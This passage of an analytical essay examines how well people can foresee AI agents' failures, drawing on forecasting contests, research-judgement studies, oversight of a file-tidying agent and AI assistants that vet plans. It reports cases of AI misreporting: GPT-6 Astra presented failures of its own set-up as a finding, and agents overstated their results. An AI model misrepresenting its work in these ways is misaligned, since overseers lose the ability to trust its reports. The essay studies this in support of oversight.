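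Bots have done even better in an open competition, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't match the best human forecasters.

A typical tournament question is whether a company will file to sell shares before a certain date. The developer instead needs to know what the agent will delete if it gets permission to tidy up the software. This is a conditional forecast, because it depends on a choice the developer has yet to make. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander interviewed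 in November thought that AI had improved but was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

A conditional forecast can also mislead about causes. If developers forbid deletions mainly on their messiest projects, files might go missing more often on projects with the ban, even if the ban prevents losses. The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The developer can similarly run the agent on two copies of the software, one with the ban and one without. Several runs would show what the ban does in these conditions, so the developer wouldn't have to foresee it.

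Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. This error alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. A company that bases an agent's limits on what it expects next year's models to be able to do will probably make those limits too loose.

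### Research results and research judgement

Comparisons of how well people and AI predict research results still mostly favour people, but they used weaker models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, received the same evidence about 100 possible advances in AI research. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%, barely above chance. Many of the events had already happened when the people answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have partly remembered an answer.

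*Edustories* (2026) asked teaching experts and language models to predict how real classroom cases had turned out. The experts were right in 57% to 64% of cases and the models in 46% to 58%. The experts were much better than the models at recognising when a teacher's approach had worked in the long term. The best model tested, Qwen-3-30B, is far smaller than the leading systems, so this result doesn't show that experts would outperform the leading systems.

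Recent models are better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth researching. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention a broader analysis in which AI showed better judgement about experiments than human experts, so the weakness may be specific to some fields. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories did rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

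Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

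*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of the same test. In a pilot experiment measuring other models' abilities, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up was at fault. An experienced researcher who saw so many empty answers would probably have suspected the set-up first.

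These results are compatible with those of the forecasting tournaments. In a tournament, someone else has chosen the question and defined what counts as an answer. A researcher has to notice which of many results matter and whether something has gone wrong, and a supervisor's work is often more like the researcher's.

Epoch's findings include evidence both for and against the view that people can predict AI failures. Several models shared the same weaknesses, so a supervisor who knows about them can ask for a second attempt and look at the failed runs. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so nobody could have predicted the 17-point gap between them from that index. Knowledge of models' weaknesses also goes out of date quickly. In October, the best models in the test averaged 65%, and Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because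 Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

### Knowing more and acting in time

One objection to the premise that people know things an AI doesn't is that a capable AI can look up the facts and infer what people want. It may even learn their taste. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. The best general models' ratings matched the scientists' only weakly. But a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better, and its agreement with scientists came close to the level of agreement among human peer reviewers.

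So the scientists' judgement gave them an advantage over a general model, but a model trained on their recorded ratings gained much of that advantage. A defender of the premise can reply that the trained model learned what these scientists valued at one time. If a new result makes an old question interesting again, or a funder changes its aims, somebody has to supply new ratings. That contribution matters, but a few thousand people can make it for everyone who uses the model, so it doesn't show that each AI agent needs a supervisor with special knowledge.

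The obvious objection to the third premise, about acting in time, is that faster agents leave people less time to act. Setting limits in advance answers much of this objection, but deciding what to ban requires predicting what the agent might do. So as agents become faster, the third premise depends more on the premise about predicting failures.

Limits are also better at preventing actions than at preventing bad conclusions. No permission setting would have stopped GPT-6 Astra from misreading its empty runs. The supervisor has plenty of time to catch this kind of error, because a false finding does no harm until somebody relies on it. But the error is hard to notice, and more time helps only if the supervisor knows where to look.

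### What a supervisor can add

How much a supervisor can add depends on what the AI lacks. The developer might have three different agents, all much faster than any person.

One agent foresees less than the developer. It does each step of the tidying well but doesn't predict that renaming a file will break another team's report on Friday. The developer can warn it, which helps if the warning comes early enough to make up for the developer's slower response or if the agent waits for it. The developer can also question the agent's first attempt and decide which of its results matter. Epoch's tests suggest that current models still need this kind of help with research.

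Another agent foresees more than the developer but lacks some facts or doesn't know the company's aims. It can better predict which deletions will break the software, but it doesn't know that the customer called an hour ago to ask for the old records. The developer should tell it about the call and let it work out the consequences. Correcting its forecasts by hand would usually make them worse, as it did for most of the bail judges. The developer now helps by supplying information, which is most useful before the agent starts.

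The last agent has the facts, predicts events better than anyone in the company, and can usually guess what people want. But it lacks the authority to decide whether the sales team or the privacy officer should get their way about the customer's records. A person can take days to make that decision, so it is not a case of human foresight making up for a slow response.

This kind of authority can become empty. The manager will want to know how likely the customer is to return and how large a fine the company risks, and the agent can estimate both better than anyone else. If it reports only the fine, the manager will probably choose deletion. The manager needs to be able to ask for the other estimate, get a second opinion and change the decision later. Better foresight also doesn't necessarily make an agent more obedient, so the company still needs limits that the agent can't get around.

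The same AI can resemble each of these agents on different tasks. The political science models could be trusted to improve a study's design but not to choose its question. A supervisor who overrides the model's design changes will probably make the study worse, while accepting its question may waste the whole study. Supervisors therefore have to know which kind of task they are dealing with, and their own impression is a poor guide when the AI's abilities don't follow human ideas of difficulty. A record of who turned out to be right in past disagreements on each kind of task would be a better guide.

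### Foresight from an AI assistant

The developer could also get help predicting what the agent will do. Suppose a second AI reads the agent's plan and warns that the agent will probably delete the folder with the customer's records, and the developer then blocks the deletion. It isn't obvious that this counts as human anticipation.

In one sense, a person who acts on a machine's warning has anticipated the problem. A ship's captain who changes course because of a weather forecast has anticipated the storm, even though satellites and computers detected it. The captain understands what the forecast means for this ship and weighs the danger against the delay. The developer does the same by considering the warning along with what they know about the customer.

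But if the developer blocks whatever the assistant flags, the assistant does all the anticipating and the developer only adds a delay. The company could connect the assistant directly to the agent and stop the deletion sooner, much as Claude Code's auto mode does. If the outcome would never differ without the person, the arrangement may be safe, but it isn't evidence that human foresight can make up for machine speed.

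The person can add something only if they can check the assistant's warnings, starting with its track record. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

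An overconfident forecast can still be useful if its errors are consistent. If an assistant gives 100 plans a 90% chance of being safe and only 60 are safe, the developer can read its "90%" as 60% and check the plans with the lowest ratings first. However, developers have to establish this consistency separately for each kind of task. In *SciPredict*, the models' confidence didn't even distinguish their better predictions from their worse ones.

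Rare disasters are much harder to check in this way. Suppose an assistant approves *n* plans and none causes harm. The true rate of harm, *p*, could still be as high as the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 300 harmless plans, the developer can be reasonably confident only that fewer than one approved plan in 100 causes harm. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless plans. Greater reliability therefore takes longer to demonstrate, and a new version of the model may reset the count.

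The assistant should also not share the agent's blind spots. Hong reports that the models in Epoch's tests preferred their own output to better human work. If the assistant and the agent use the same model, the assistant may find a bad plan convincing for the same reason that the agent proposed it. The person also cannot rely on the agent's account of its success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a new AI training method and compared the results with a method that human researchers had published. The agents achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, but Owen and Bye warn that AI "will claim otherwise".

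The person therefore needs access to evidence that neither AI has summarised. In Epoch's pilot experiment, this meant opening some of the failed runs, seeing that they contained no answer, and repeating a few with room for longer output. The developer can open the folder. Many forecasts can't be checked this directly. If an assistant warns that a software design will cause security problems in three years, the developer can examine its reasons and its record on similar designs, but must decide before anyone can know whether the warning was right.
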